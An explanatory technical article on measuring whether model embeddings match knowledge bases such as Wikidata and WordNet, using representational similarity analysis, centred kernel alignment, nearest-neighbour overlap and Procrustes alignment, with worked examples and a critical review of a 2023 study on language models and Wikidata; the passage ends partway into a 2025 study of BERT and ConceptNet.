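# Comparing embedding spaces with knowledge bases: what representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment can establish

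## Embeddings, knowledge bases and how their geometry is compared

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an item, such as a word, an image or a gene. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and 300 numbers fix a point in a space of 300 dimensions. A set of embeddings is therefore an arrangement of points, and this arrangement is its geometry. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, has 300 numbers for each word. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, has 768. Models with many layers compute a new list for every item at every layer, so a claim about "the geometry of BERT" is a claim about one layer and one chosen set of items.

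Training adjusts the coordinates of these points until the model does a task well, such as predicting a missing word. A single coordinate rarely has a meaning anyone could state, but the distances between points are easier to interpret. In a typical space of word embeddings, "dog" is close to "wolf" and far from "Thursday".

A knowledge base is a structured record of facts that people have compiled. Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, links entities by named relations, as in (Paris, capital of, France). WordNet arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The Gene Ontology provides terms for what genes do, and curators attach these terms to individual genes. In the loose sense used here, a road map is also a knowledge base, because it records where places lie relative to one another.

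Embeddings and knowledge bases both contain information about which things are alike, and researchers compare them to find out whether a model has learned structure that people had already recorded. The comparison usually produces a single number, which is easy to compute but also easy to misread, partly because several formulas that behave differently are all called "similarity".

### Likeness between relations

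A model's coordinates cannot be matched directly with a knowledge base's entries. Nothing in Wikidata corresponds to the 212th coordinate of a GloVe vector, and that coordinate has no connection with the 212th coordinate of another model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, faced the same problem in comparing computer models of vision with brain scans, because they could not tell which unit of the model corresponded to which location in the scan. Instead of comparing activity patterns directly, they calculated how dissimilar each system's responses to every pair of pictures were, then compared the two tables of dissimilarities.

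The idea behind this goes back at least to 1970, when the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that an internal representation need not resemble its object. Whatever represents a square in someone's head need not be square, but it should be closer to whatever represents a rectangle than to whatever represents a flash of green light. They called this second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among the representations match the relations among the objects.

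The relations between items in one space can be preserved in another to different degrees. At a minimum, each item keeps its nearest neighbour. A closer match keeps each item's ten nearest neighbours, and the closest keeps the whole ranking of distances between pairs. With enough points, that ranking alone determines the configuration almost entirely, up to rotation, reflection and overall size. The measures below differ mainly in how much of this structure must be preserved for a high score.

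### From a knowledge base to a matrix of distances

To compare embeddings with a knowledge base, a researcher needs a dissimilarity matrix for each. The matrix has one row and one column per item, and each cell holds the distance between two items. The term is "dissimilarity" because some estimators can return negative values, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out, and a true distance cannot be negative. The embedding matrix follows from the coordinates, but someone has to decide what distance means in a knowledge base. The knowledge base's matrix is called a reference matrix, meaning one computed from external knowledge and not from the model.

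When the knowledge base is a graph, the obvious way to measure the distance between two items is to count the steps between them. In a small taxonomy, for example, dog and wolf might sit under canine, canine under animal, and animal under organism, while oak and rose sit under woody plant, woody plant under plant, and plant under organism. The path from dog to wolf goes up one step and down one, so its length is 2. The path from dog to oak goes up three steps to organism and down three, so its length is 6. The reference matrix for the four items therefore has a distance of 2 for each pair within a group and 6 for each pair between groups. This matrix will serve as the running example.

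Path length is a less reliable measure of relatedness in Wikidata than in a simple tree. Every person in Wikidata is an instance of "human", so any two people are at most two steps apart, whether they are a married couple or a pharaoh and a footballer. Researchers who use path lengths therefore have to choose which relations a path can follow, and the reference matrix depends on that choice.

Other knowledge bases attach labels to items, so a researcher can measure similarity by counting shared labels. A common formula is the Jaccard index, the number of labels two items share divided by the number that at least one of them has. In the small taxonomy, each item's ancestors can serve as its labels. Dog and wolf have identical sets (canine, animal, organism), so their overlap is 1 and their distance, one minus the overlap, is 0. Dog and oak share only organism out of five labels in all, so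 their overlap is 0.2 and their distance is 0.8. The same method works for gene annotations. Researchers can refine it by weighting each shared label by its rarity, since sharing a term that half the genome has says little about whether two genes are similar. Whichever formula is used, two genes that have not been studied much will look dissimilar because they are missing annotations.

A researcher can also train a second set of embeddings on the knowledge base itself. The simplest well-known method is TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013. Its input is a list of facts written as triples (head, relation, tail), such as (Paris, capital of, France). It learns one vector for each entity and one for each relation, and training aims to bring the head vector h plus the relation vector r close to the tail vector t. For each true triple, the program makes a false one by replacing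 the head or the tail with a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors to make the distance ‖h + r − t‖ smaller for the true triple than for the false one by at least a fixed margin.

This method produces distances between entities as a side effect. If dog plus "is a" lands near canine, and wolf plus "is a" does too, then dog and wolf must lie near each other. Unlike a path count, the method can use every relation at once. However, the reference matrix is now the output of another trained model, with its own random starting point and settings, so a careful comparison would repeat the training a few times to see how much the distances change.

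### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, correlates the two dissimilarity matrices over the same items. Each matrix is symmetric with zeros down the diagonal, so only the cells on one side of the diagonal count. For n items that leaves n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation between d_X(i, j) and d_Y(i, j), over all pairs i < j

Suppose a model with a single coordinate places dog at 0, wolf at 1, oak at 5 and rose at 7. These four items form six pairs.

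| Pair | Distance in the model | Distance in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 1 | 2 |
| dog, oak | 5 | 6 |
| dog, rose | 7 | 6 |
| wolf, oak | 4 | 6 |
| wolf, rose | 6 | 6 |
| oak, rose | 2 | 2 |

The model's distances average 4.17 and the taxonomy's 4.67. Subtracting each average from its column, multiplying the two columns cell by cell and adding up the products gives 21.33. The squared deviations sum to 26.83 for the model and 21.33 for the taxonomy. The Pearson correlation is 21.33 / √(26.83 × 21.33), or about 0.89.

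That number depends on two choices that another researcher could have made differently. One is how to measure distance within each space. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, and correlation distance is one minus the correlation between their coordinates. In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) used cosine similarity within each of several language models and Pearson correlation between them. The correlation between the two layers of each of two older models, ELMO and GoogleLM, was about 0.75 to 0.80, while the correlation between BERT's first and last layers was about 0.35. Abnar and colleagues attribute part of the gap to depth, because ten other layers lie between those two in BERT.

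The other choice is which correlation coefficient to use between the matrices. Pearson's coefficient assumes that distances in one space are a linear function of distances in the other. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) consider this hard to justify in most cases and recommend comparing only the order of the distances. This is harder with knowledge bases, because a taxonomy produces many tied distances and rank correlations handle ties differently. Spearman's coefficient, the Pearson correlation of the ranks, is 0.83 in the example. Kendall's τ_A takes every pair of cells, counts those that both matrices put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of all pairs, tied or not. It is 8/15, about 0.53, even though the model makes no ordering mistakes, since both of its within-group distances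 are smaller than all four of its between-group distances.

Nili and colleagues still have a good reason to prefer τ_A. They simulated brain data from a known geometry of 92 images, then scored several candidate matrices against the data, including the true matrix and some that recorded only categories. Spearman's coefficient ranked two of the category matrices significantly above the true one, whereas τ_A ranked the true one first. Researchers testing whether a plain taxonomy or a more detailed structure fits a model better should therefore not use Spearman's coefficient, because it favours the taxonomy.

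With Euclidean distances, RSA does not change when either space is rotated, reflected or shifted, because these operations preserve distances. Doubling the size of a space also has no effect, because correlation does not depend on units. If RSA uses a rank correlation, it is also unchanged by any transformation of the distances that preserves their order. Such a transformation can change a Pearson correlation. In the example, squaring the model's distances but not the taxonomy's lowers it from 0.89 to 0.80. Cosine distance is unaffected by rotation but not by a shift, which moves the points relative to the origin from which angles are measured. Correlation distance generally changes under both rotation and shifts, since it involves subtracting the average of each vector's coordinates, and rotation changes that average. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel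 Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe RSA in general as sensitive to rotation, which is true for correlation distance but not for Euclidean or cosine distance.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, works with similarities instead of distances. Write the embeddings of n items as a matrix X with one row per item, and the second space as Y. The table K = XXᵀ contains the inner product of every item with every other, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. L = YYᵀ does the same for the second space. Next comes centring, which amounts to moving the origin of each space to the average of its points. Linear CKA is then the sum of the products of matching cells in the two centred tables, divided by the size of each table:

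CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The first form is the cosine of the angle between two centred kernel matrices, which is how the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score. The score runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues brought the measure into common use for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), where they point out that statisticians had long known the linear case as the RV coefficient.

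In the second form of the equation, YᵀX contains the product of every feature of one space with every feature of the other, summed over items. Comparing how the two spaces relate items to each other is therefore equivalent to adding up the squared covariances of every such pair of features, and it does not require deciding which features correspond.

In the running example, we can represent the taxonomy with one feature, −1 for the animals and +1 for the plants. The model's positions average 3.25, so centring them gives −3.25, −2.25, 1.75 and 3.75. Multiplying each centred position by its feature value and adding the results gives 3.25 + 2.25 + 1.75 + 3.75 = 11. The squared centred positions sum to 32.75 and the squared feature values to 4, so CKA is 11² / (32.75 × 4) = 121/131, or about 0.92. When each space has a single feature, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two features.

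The CKA score of 0.92 and the RSA score of 0.89 are not directly comparable, because the two measures have different scales and use different references. The ±1 coding used for CKA puts dog and wolf at the same point, whereas the path lengths used for RSA keep them 2 apart. If the CKA kernel is instead built from the path lengths, treated as squared distances, the score is 0.90.

That last step relies on a close link between RSA and CKA. If D² is the table of squared Euclidean distances and H is the centring matrix (the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every cell), then the centred version of K equals −½ HD²H. A dissimilarity matrix of this kind therefore contains the same information as a centred kernel. CKA then subtracts the average of every row and every column and takes a cosine, whereas RSA with Pearson's coefficient subtracts a single overall average from the off-diagonal cells.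 The results are usually close, but they don't have to be.

Like Euclidean RSA, linear CKA does not change under rotation, reflection, a shift or a uniform change of size. It does change when one direction of a space is stretched more than another, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. An older family of measures, canonical correlation analysis, ignores every invertible linear transformation, including uneven stretching and shearing. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property returns the same value for every embedding that has at least as many dimensions as items, provided the items are linearly independent. An analysis of 200 nouns with BERT has far more dimensions (768) than items. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the amount of spread along each direction is meaningful, since networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar dominant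 directions.

A model's embeddings can fully encode a distinction from a knowledge base and still have a low CKA with it, as a variant of the example shows. Suppose a model has two coordinates, one that separates animals from plants and one that separates the tame or cultivated (dog, rose) from the wild (wolf, oak). The four items then form a rectangle. If the rectangle is a square, CKA against the animal/plant feature is 0.71. If the animal/plant side is twice as long as the other, CKA is 0.97, and if it is half as long, 0.24. In all three cases a probe, meaning a small model trained to predict a property from embeddings, could predict perfectly which items are animals. CKA differs between the cases because it measures how much of the geometry a structure takes up.

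CKA also has a kernel version for cases where plain inner products seem too crude. The usual choice replaces each inner product with exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²), which is close to 1 for neighbours and falls towards 0 for distant pairs. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls, and a small σ makes the score depend mostly on which points are close together. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so that rescaling the space doesn't change the score. In most of their experiments the kernel and linear versions gave similar results, and most later work uses the linear one.

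### Neighbours and rotations

Large distances dominate both RSA and CKA. Move the oak and the rose in the example from 5 and 7 to 405 and 407, and both scores rise to almost exactly 1 against the animal/plant division, whatever happens inside each group. A researcher who cares about fine detail, such as whether wolves are closer to dogs than to cats, can use nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, list its k nearest neighbours in one space and its k nearest in the other, count the names on both lists, divide by k, and average over items:

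Overlap = average over items i of (number of shared neighbours of i) / k

With k = 1 the example scores 1, because dog and wolf are each other's nearest neighbour in both the model and the taxonomy, and so are oak and rose. Moving the plants to 405 and 407 doesn't change the score. Like the other measures, the score ignores rotation, shift and resizing, but it also ignores any distortion that leaves each item's nearest neighbours the same. If the lists were random, each of the k neighbours would appear on the other list with probability k/(n − 1), which is 1/3 here, so small sets of items can get fairly high scores by chance. Taxonomies can also produce ties. With k = 2 the dog's second neighbour in the taxonomy could be the oak or the rose, both at distance 6, and the score depends on how the software breaks the tie.

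Some researchers use CKNNA, a hybrid measure that computes CKA only over pairs of items that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both spaces. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting in fine-tuned models, gives the formula. If every pair is included, even each item paired with itself, the formula reduces to CKA.

Procrustes alignment takes a more literal approach: turn one cloud of points until it lies as nearly as possible on top of the other, then measure what gap remains. With both sets centred at the origin,

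d(X, Y) = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. A standard matrix decomposition finds the best Q directly, without a search. If the spaces have different numbers of dimensions, one can pad the smaller with zeros. In this form overall size still counts. To remove it, divide each cloud by its size and report the angle between the two after the best rotation. In the example a rotation of a line can only flip it or leave it alone, and the angle is arccos(11/√131), about 16 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.96, whose square is the CKA of 0.92.

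With more dimensions, Procrustes alignment and CKA differ. Both depend on the singular values of YᵀX, which are roughly the strengths of the separate directions along which the spaces vary together. Procrustes alignment adds up these strengths, while CKA adds up their squares, so CKA gives more weight to a single strong shared direction and less to several weak ones. Unlike RSA and CKA, Procrustes alignment also overlays the items, which makes it possible to see which of them fit badly. In the example, the oak accounts for nearly half of the remaining squared gap because it sits too close to the animals.

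*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) places this procedure in a family that runs from strict to lenient. If Q can only reorder the coordinates, two spaces match only if their individual units do. If Q can also rotate the space, the result is Procrustes alignment. If the variance is first made equal in all directions, the result is a version of canonical correlation. The paper also notes that Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality (if A and B are each close to C, then A and B cannot be far apart), while the usual scores from RSA and CKA do not.

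Fairly high CKA scores with the same knowledge base are not evidence that two models resemble each other. Suppose the knowledge base records both divisions of the four items, animal/plant and tame/wild, with equal weight, while one model encodes only the first division and another encodes only the second. Each model has a CKA of 0.71 with the knowledge base, but their CKA with each other is 0.

| Measure | What it compares | Leaves the score unchanged | Changes the score |
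|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | All pairwise distances | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform resizing | Uneven stretching; bending the scale of distances |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, rank correlation | The order of all pairwise distances | The same, and any bending that keeps the order | Uneven stretching that reorders distances |
| Linear CKA | Centred inner products | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform resizing | Uneven stretching |
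| Nearest-neighbour overlap | The k closest items to each item | Anything that keeps those neighbours in place | Local reshuffling, however slight |
| Procrustes angle | Positions after the best rotation | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform resizing | Uneven stretching |

### Whether a score beats chance

The textbook significance test is unsuitable for the correlation of 0.89 over six pairs because it assumes six independent observations, and these six distances come from only four animals and plants. Changing the wolf's position, for example, changes three of the distances. The test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.008, which would mean that unrelated data produce a correlation at least this high less than 1% of the time, but that p-value is wrong because the distances aren't independent. With 100 items there are 4,950 distances, and each item affects 99 of them. The ratio of pairs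 to items grows as items are added, which makes the textbook p-value even more misleadingly small.

The remedy is a permutation test, known to statisticians as the Mantel test after Nathan Mantel, who proposed a version in 1967 for studying clusters of disease. The test shuffles the item names in one matrix, so that the row and column for "dog" might now stand opposite those for "rose", and computes the score again. It repeats this for every possible shuffle, or for several thousand random ones. The resulting scores form the permutation null, and the p-value is the share of them that equal or exceed the real score. Shuffling names moves whole rows and columns together, so every shuffled matrix still describes a possible arrangement of points, with the same dependence among its cells as the original. Shuffling the cells one by one would destroy that dependence and repeat the error of treating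 the cells as independent.

The four names in the example can be assigned in 24 ways, but many of them give the same taxonomy matrix. Swapping dog with wolf leaves the matrix unchanged, as does swapping oak with rose or exchanging the animals with the plants. Eight of the 24 assignments reproduce the original matrix, and there are only three distinct pairings, in which dog shares a group with wolf, oak or rose. Their correlations with the model are 0.89, −0.45 and −0.45. The true pairing has the highest correlation, so the p-value is 1/3, the lowest this test can give. It would still be 1/3 if the model had put the animals at one point and the plants at another, for a perfect correlation of 1.

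Nili and colleagues set a minimum of seven items for this permutation test, because six allow only 720 shuffles, and their software requires 20. With a coarse taxonomy, many shuffles produce the same matrix, and the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of distinct matrices. Two groups of three items allow 10, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1. Two groups of four allow 35, so an equal two-way split needs at least eight items to get below the customary 0.05. A deeper hierarchy or a map, with many different distances, has fewer symmetries and needs fewer items.

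The same shuffling works for CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap and Procrustes alignment. The three pairings have CKA scores of 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, which average to 1/3, whereas the three correlations average to 0. The CKA score expected by chance is therefore above zero, and Murphy and colleagues showed with random matrices that it rises towards 1 as embeddings have more dimensions relative to the number of items. This makes a CKA score hard to interpret without a shuffled score for comparison.

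Even a very small p-value supports only the conclusion that the two matrices are related. Nili and colleagues call this a very low bar, because many quite different models passed it in their brain data. A taxonomy of animals and plants will correlate with a model that has learned the taxonomy, but also with one that has learned which things are green. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to compare several reference matrices with the same embeddings, or use a partial correlation to control for one matrix while testing another.

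### Noise, and the choice of items

A score can also fall below 1 because the reference matrix contains noise, which no model can predict. This happens when the matrix comes from people's judgements or brain scans. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score a perfect model would reach given the data. In the brain recordings that Abnar and colleagues used, the RSA between pairs of people reading the same story averaged about 0.55, so it would be unreasonable to expect a language model to score 1.

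Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the ceiling. For the upper bound, they average everyone's matrices, correlate the average with each person's own matrix, and take the mean of the correlations. This is too high because each person's matrix contributes to the average. For the lower bound, they leave each person out of the average before comparing, which makes the result a little too low. A model that scores between the bounds has explained all the explainable variation in the data. A curated taxonomy also contains errors and arbitrary decisions, but it usually exists in only one version, so there is nothing to average and no ceiling can be computed. Two independently built knowledge bases for the same items would provide a rough substitute.

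The items are also a sample, and the score can depend on which ones were chosen. Dog, wolf, oak and rose make an easier test than coral, yeast and seaweed. Researchers estimate this dependence with the bootstrap. They draw as many items as there were originally, at random and with repeats allowed, recompute the score, and do this a thousand times. The spread of the results indicates how much the score might change with another selection of the same sort. Two copies of the same item are at distance zero in both spaces, so their cells have to be removed or they inflate the agreement. The bootstrap is also better than shuffling names for deciding which of two reference matrices fits a model more closely. Shuffling simulates a matrix unrelated to the model, but the question here is whether two matrices that are both related to the model fit it equally well. Nili and colleagues warn that the basic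 bootstrap is slightly optimistic. It also redraws only from the items originally chosen, so resampling mammals and trees gives no information about fungi.

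## Language models compared with Wikidata

In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared the word embeddings of 21 language models with embeddings of Wikidata. They hoped to settle a dispute over whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In a survey they cite, 51% of respondents agreed that it could in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power, and 49% disagreed. They reasoned that if a model's word vectors are arranged like the Wikidata embeddings, the model has learned from text alone something about how people organise concepts.

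### Models, words and graph embeddings

The models belong to four families. Meta's OPT models have 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI have 70 million to 6.9 billion, and the BERT models have 4.4 million to 110 million. The GPT family consists of four versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and ada-002, which OpenAI offered as a service for turning text into vectors. The paper lists ada-002 at 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3 model, but OpenAI has not published the model's size. The results describe models available in 2023, most of which were small even at that time.

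For Wikidata, Christiansen and colleagues used three ready-made sets of graph embeddings. The first, made with BigGraph, a system for very large graphs, gives every entity in a 2019 copy of Wikidata a vector of 200 numbers and places linked entities close together. The other two have 512 numbers per entity and cover Wikidata5m, a subset of about five million entities. One uses TransE, which places related entities a fixed step apart. The other uses ComplEx, which represents entities and relations by complex numbers and scores a fact by multiplying their vectors together, so it does not require a fixed step between related entities.

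The items are 20,000 common English words that are also one-word names of Wikidata entities. This excludes multi-word names such as "New York" and nearly all people's full names. It also gives each word a single vector in the language model, however many meanings the word has. The researchers used 16,000 of the words to learn a map from each language model's space to each graph space, and kept the other 4,000 for testing.

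### Retrieving a word from its position

The main test uses Procrustes alignment. The researchers first use principal component analysis to reduce the language model's vectors to 200 or 512 dimensions, keeping the directions along which they vary most. They then fit a rotation and a single change of scale to the 16,000 training words. They apply the same rotation to each test word, which gives it a position in the graph space. The word counts as a hit if its own entity is among the k test entities nearest to that position, and precision at k is the share of test words that are hits. A random guess succeeds with probability k/4,000, which is 1.25% for k = 50.

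Precision at 50 for common words, with the largest model of each family, was as follows.

| Model | BigGraph | TransE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 | 27.6% | 65.1% | 47.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 20.3% | 52.9% | 44.4% |
| BERT-base | 23.9% | 50.8% | 39.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 12.6% | 23.5% | 22.8% |

The best score is 52 times chance level and the worst is 10 times. With 4,000 test words, the sampling error is below one percentage point, and the rotation was fitted without those words, so neither luck nor memorised pairs can explain the scores.

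The differences between columns are harder to interpret. All three graph spaces come from Wikidata, yet the same ada-002 vectors score 27.6% against one and 65.1% against another. Each precision score measures agreement with one algorithm's embedding of Wikidata rather than with Wikidata itself. BigGraph covers far more entities with fewer coordinates, which may make its neighbourhoods coarser. TransE may also have an advantage by design, since Bordes and colleagues invented it partly because word embeddings already placed some related words a constant step apart.

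A model can also score well on precision at 50 without capturing much detail. If the 4,000 test words fell into 80 topics of 50 words each, and a model placed every word in the right topic but at random within it, its precision at 50 would be 100% and its precision at 1 only 2%. A score of 65% could therefore come from grouping words fairly coarsely by topic, without the finer distinctions that Wikidata records within a topic.

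Christiansen and colleagues repeated the retrieval test with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They fitted a separate regression to predict each coordinate of the graph space from all the coordinates of the language model's space. Such a map can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it, so a hit shows only that a linear function can compute an entity's position from the word's vector. This is close to what a probe shows, and it is weaker evidence of shared geometry than a hit after a rotation.

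### Larger models and better retrieval

The word "converge" in the paper's title refers to the tendency of precision to rise with model size. Christiansen and colleagues plotted precision against size for four values of k, three graph embeddings, four model families and two kinds of map, and fitted a straight line to each of the 96 plots. The slope was positive in 90 of them (96.9% of the plots for TransE and for BigGraph, and 87.5% of those for ComplEx). The six exceptions were all in the GPT and BERT families, and every OPT and Pythia line rose. With ridge regression, precision sometimes dropped at the largest model, which the researchers attribute to noise in the extra dimensions.

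Finding 90 positive slopes out of 96 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four values of k come from the same ranked lists, each family has only five or six models, and a slope counts as positive however slight it is. Size is also a poor predictor of score across families. BERT-base has about a sixtieth of the parameters of Pythia-6.9B but scores more than twice as high against TransE. Even within the BERT family, some of the improvement may come from larger models having more dimensions, since the smallest has 128 per word, fewer than either kind of graph embedding.

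Model width can inflate a size trend in other ways too. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues compared models with one another and found that size trends in CKA and Procrustes distance largely disappear after a correction for chance. Retrieval of unseen words is less vulnerable because its chance level is 1.25% whatever the model's width. The size trend within families is probably real for these models, though its cause is uncertain.

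More training doesn't necessarily have the same effect as more parameters. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) used RSA to compare the input embeddings of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, at 153 checkpoints, with human ratings of word similarity and with annotations such as part of speech. The correlation with one set of similarity ratings came close to its final value within the first 10,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, and the correlations with linguistic annotations peaked at around 15% of training. The embeddings kept changing after that, and words of similar frequency continued to move closer together.

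Word frequency could also explain the match with Wikidata. Common words tend to name entities with many links, and both kinds of embedding may place frequent or well-connected items differently from rare ones. Christiansen and colleagues' chance level assumes that all 4,000 candidates are equally likely. This is the right baseline for a random guess, but beating it does not show whether the match reflects knowledge of concepts or sensitivity to frequency. Drawing each word's candidates only from entities of similar frequency would have separated the two.

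### Ambiguous words, places and names

Words with more meanings were harder to retrieve. The researchers grouped test words by the number of meanings WordNet gives them. For ada-002 against TransE, precision at 50 was 81.3% for words with one meaning, 76.0% for two or three, and 67.5% for four or more. The order was the same for the largest model of every family in all three graph spaces. A likely reason is that the language model's single vector for "bank" covers both rivers and money, whereas a Wikidata entity stands for only one of them.

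All three of these scores exceed the 65.1% for common words as a whole. The most likely explanation is that there were fewer candidates to choose from. Allowing for rounding, all 36 scores in this comparison are multiples of 1/400, which suggests that each group had 400 test words. Picking 50 of 400 candidates at random would include the right one 12.5% of the time, so 81.3% would be about 6.5 times chance, compared with 52 times for the 65.1%. The three groups can therefore be compared with one another but not with the overall figure.

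Ambiguity had almost no effect on the size trend. The share of rising lines was 81.2%, 79.2% and 77.1% for the three groups, consistent with 39, 38 and 37 lines out of 48. However, the steepest slope fell from 0.172 for words with one meaning to 0.129 for words with four or more.

Christiansen and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate vocabularies of world cities and personal names. Every line rose with model size for places, compared with 93.8% of lines for common words and 91.7% for names. The researchers suggest that language models may represent some kinds of concept better than others. In the precision scores, however, the order of the categories depends on the graph embedding. For ada-002 against TransE, common words reached 65.1%, places 46.5% and names 32.9%. Against BigGraph, places came first with 37.3%, followed by names with 28.5% and common words with 27.6%. The largest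 models of the other families show the same reversal. Since the language model's vectors are the same in both comparisons, at least part of the category effect must come from how the graph algorithms arrange the entities.

### Analogies

A further test uses WiQueen, a collection of analogies drawn from Wikidata, instead of graph embeddings. One item is "Hefei is to Anhui as Guiyang is to Guizhou", where each city is the capital of the Chinese province it is paired with. If the step from capital to province is constant in the model's space, Anhui − Hefei + Guiyang should land near Guizhou. (The paper reverses the subtraction, presumably by mistake, since that would point away from the province in this example.) Larger models did better in all four model families.

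Analogies are important to the study's argument because they are its only test of particular relations. A perfect analogy score does not show that a model has the same nearest-neighbour structure as the knowledge base, though Christiansen and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. A model could place all the capitals in one region and all the provinces in another, with the same offset between each capital and its province. It would solve every analogy of this type even though each capital's nearest neighbours were other capitals and its own province was far away.

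### An RSA score that is always high

Christiansen and colleagues also ran an RSA. They report its values in a supplement and say in the main text only that the trends resemble those from the retrieval tests. The problem is their formula, which flattens each table of Euclidean distances into one long vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Pearson's correlation is also a cosine, but it first subtracts the average distance from every entry. Without this step, nearly any two spaces score close to 1, because distances are all positive and two long vectors of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction.

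The size of the problem can be worked out exactly. Let the distances in the two spaces have means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and let r be the Pearson correlation between them. The average product of matching distances is m₁m₂ + r s₁s₂, and the average squared distance in the first space is m₁² + s₁². Writing c for the ratio of standard deviation to mean,

cosine = (1 + r c₁c₂) / √((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²))

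If each standard deviation is one tenth of its mean, the formula becomes (1 + 0.01r)/1.01. The score then rises only from about 0.990 for two uncorrelated sets of distances (r = 0) to 1 for perfectly correlated ones (r = 1). A moderately strong correlation of 0.5 scores about 0.995.

One tenth is a plausible ratio for embeddings, since points in many dimensions tend to lie at similar distances from one another. For random points with d independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal spread, the ratio is about 1/√(2d), which is one twentieth for d = 200. Two unrelated sets of such points would have a cosine of 0.9975. Real embeddings vary more along some directions than others, so their ratios are usually larger and the cosine for unrelated spaces is lower. The random case also shows how a false size trend could arise, because as d grows the distances become more uniform and the cosine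 rises even when the two spaces are unrelated.

The example of dog, wolf, oak and rose from the previous section shows the same problem on a small scale. The correct pairing of the model with the taxonomy has an uncentred cosine of 0.98. Pairing dog with oak or rose lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.89 to −0.45, but the uncentred cosine only to 0.75. A reader who saw 0.75 without the shuffled scores might well think the model had learned the taxonomy.

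Subtracting the mean removes this floor, but others can remain. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, used rank correlation, which is already centred, to test whether Google's Gemma 2 2B arranges words for states of water in the same way as temperatures. They made a vector for each of 18 expressions, such as "icy water" and "steam", by averaging the model's activations on texts about it and subtracting the average on other texts. They did the same for every degree from −20 to 110 °C. They took differences between pairs of water vectors, always from colder to warmer, and compared the distances among these 49 differences with the distances among the matching temperature differences.

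The rank correlation was 0.62. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels, it still averaged 0.31, and 5% of the shuffles exceeded 0.41. The shuffled average is above zero because two differences that share an endpoint resemble each other regardless of their labels, and these overlaps fall in the same places in both matrices. About half the raw score therefore comes from how the researchers built the matrices. The rest reflects something the model learned, since at most one shuffle in 5,000 matched the correlation of the true pairing.

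### From shared neighbourhoods to understanding

Christiansen and colleagues conclude that language models acquire inferential semantics, in which the meaning of an expression lies in its inferential connections with other expressions, such as the step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido is an animal". They write that language models "come to partially 'understand language', in a non-trivial sense", and consider the debate settled, but they say their results have no bearing on intentionality, the property of being about something. A version on the NeurIPS website has the more cautious title *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*, though they still call the similarity striking in the abstract.

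These results are far from showing that language models can make inferences. A short distance between Paris and France in a graph embedding indicates that the two are related, but an inference depends on which relation holds and in which direction. The distance is the same in both directions, although "Paris is in France" is true and "France is in Paris" is false. The retrieval tests use only positions. The analogy test measures relations, but only as differences between vectors, and none of the tests requires a model to draw a conclusion from a premise. Whether shared structure amounts to understanding also depends on whether the model uses that structure.

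The retrieval results support the narrower claim that, for common one-word English concepts, a rotation learned from 16,000 words places an unseen word in roughly the right region of a Wikidata embedding far more often than chance. Larger models in a family usually do better. The result is notable because a rotation cannot create neighbourhoods that the word vectors lack, and nobody gave these models the graph, although Wikidata and their training text may share sources.

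### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies used different tests and different knowledge bases, so they extend the 2023 findings but do not update the 65% figure. In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, Gawin (2025) studied relations directly, using 3,600 pairs of concepts from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts. The pairs were divided equally among category relations (a dog is an animal), part-whole relations (a wheel is part of a car) and functional relations (a stove is for cooking). He fed each pair to BERT and took the model's summary vector for the whole input. In the reference matrix, pairs with the same type of relation are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1.

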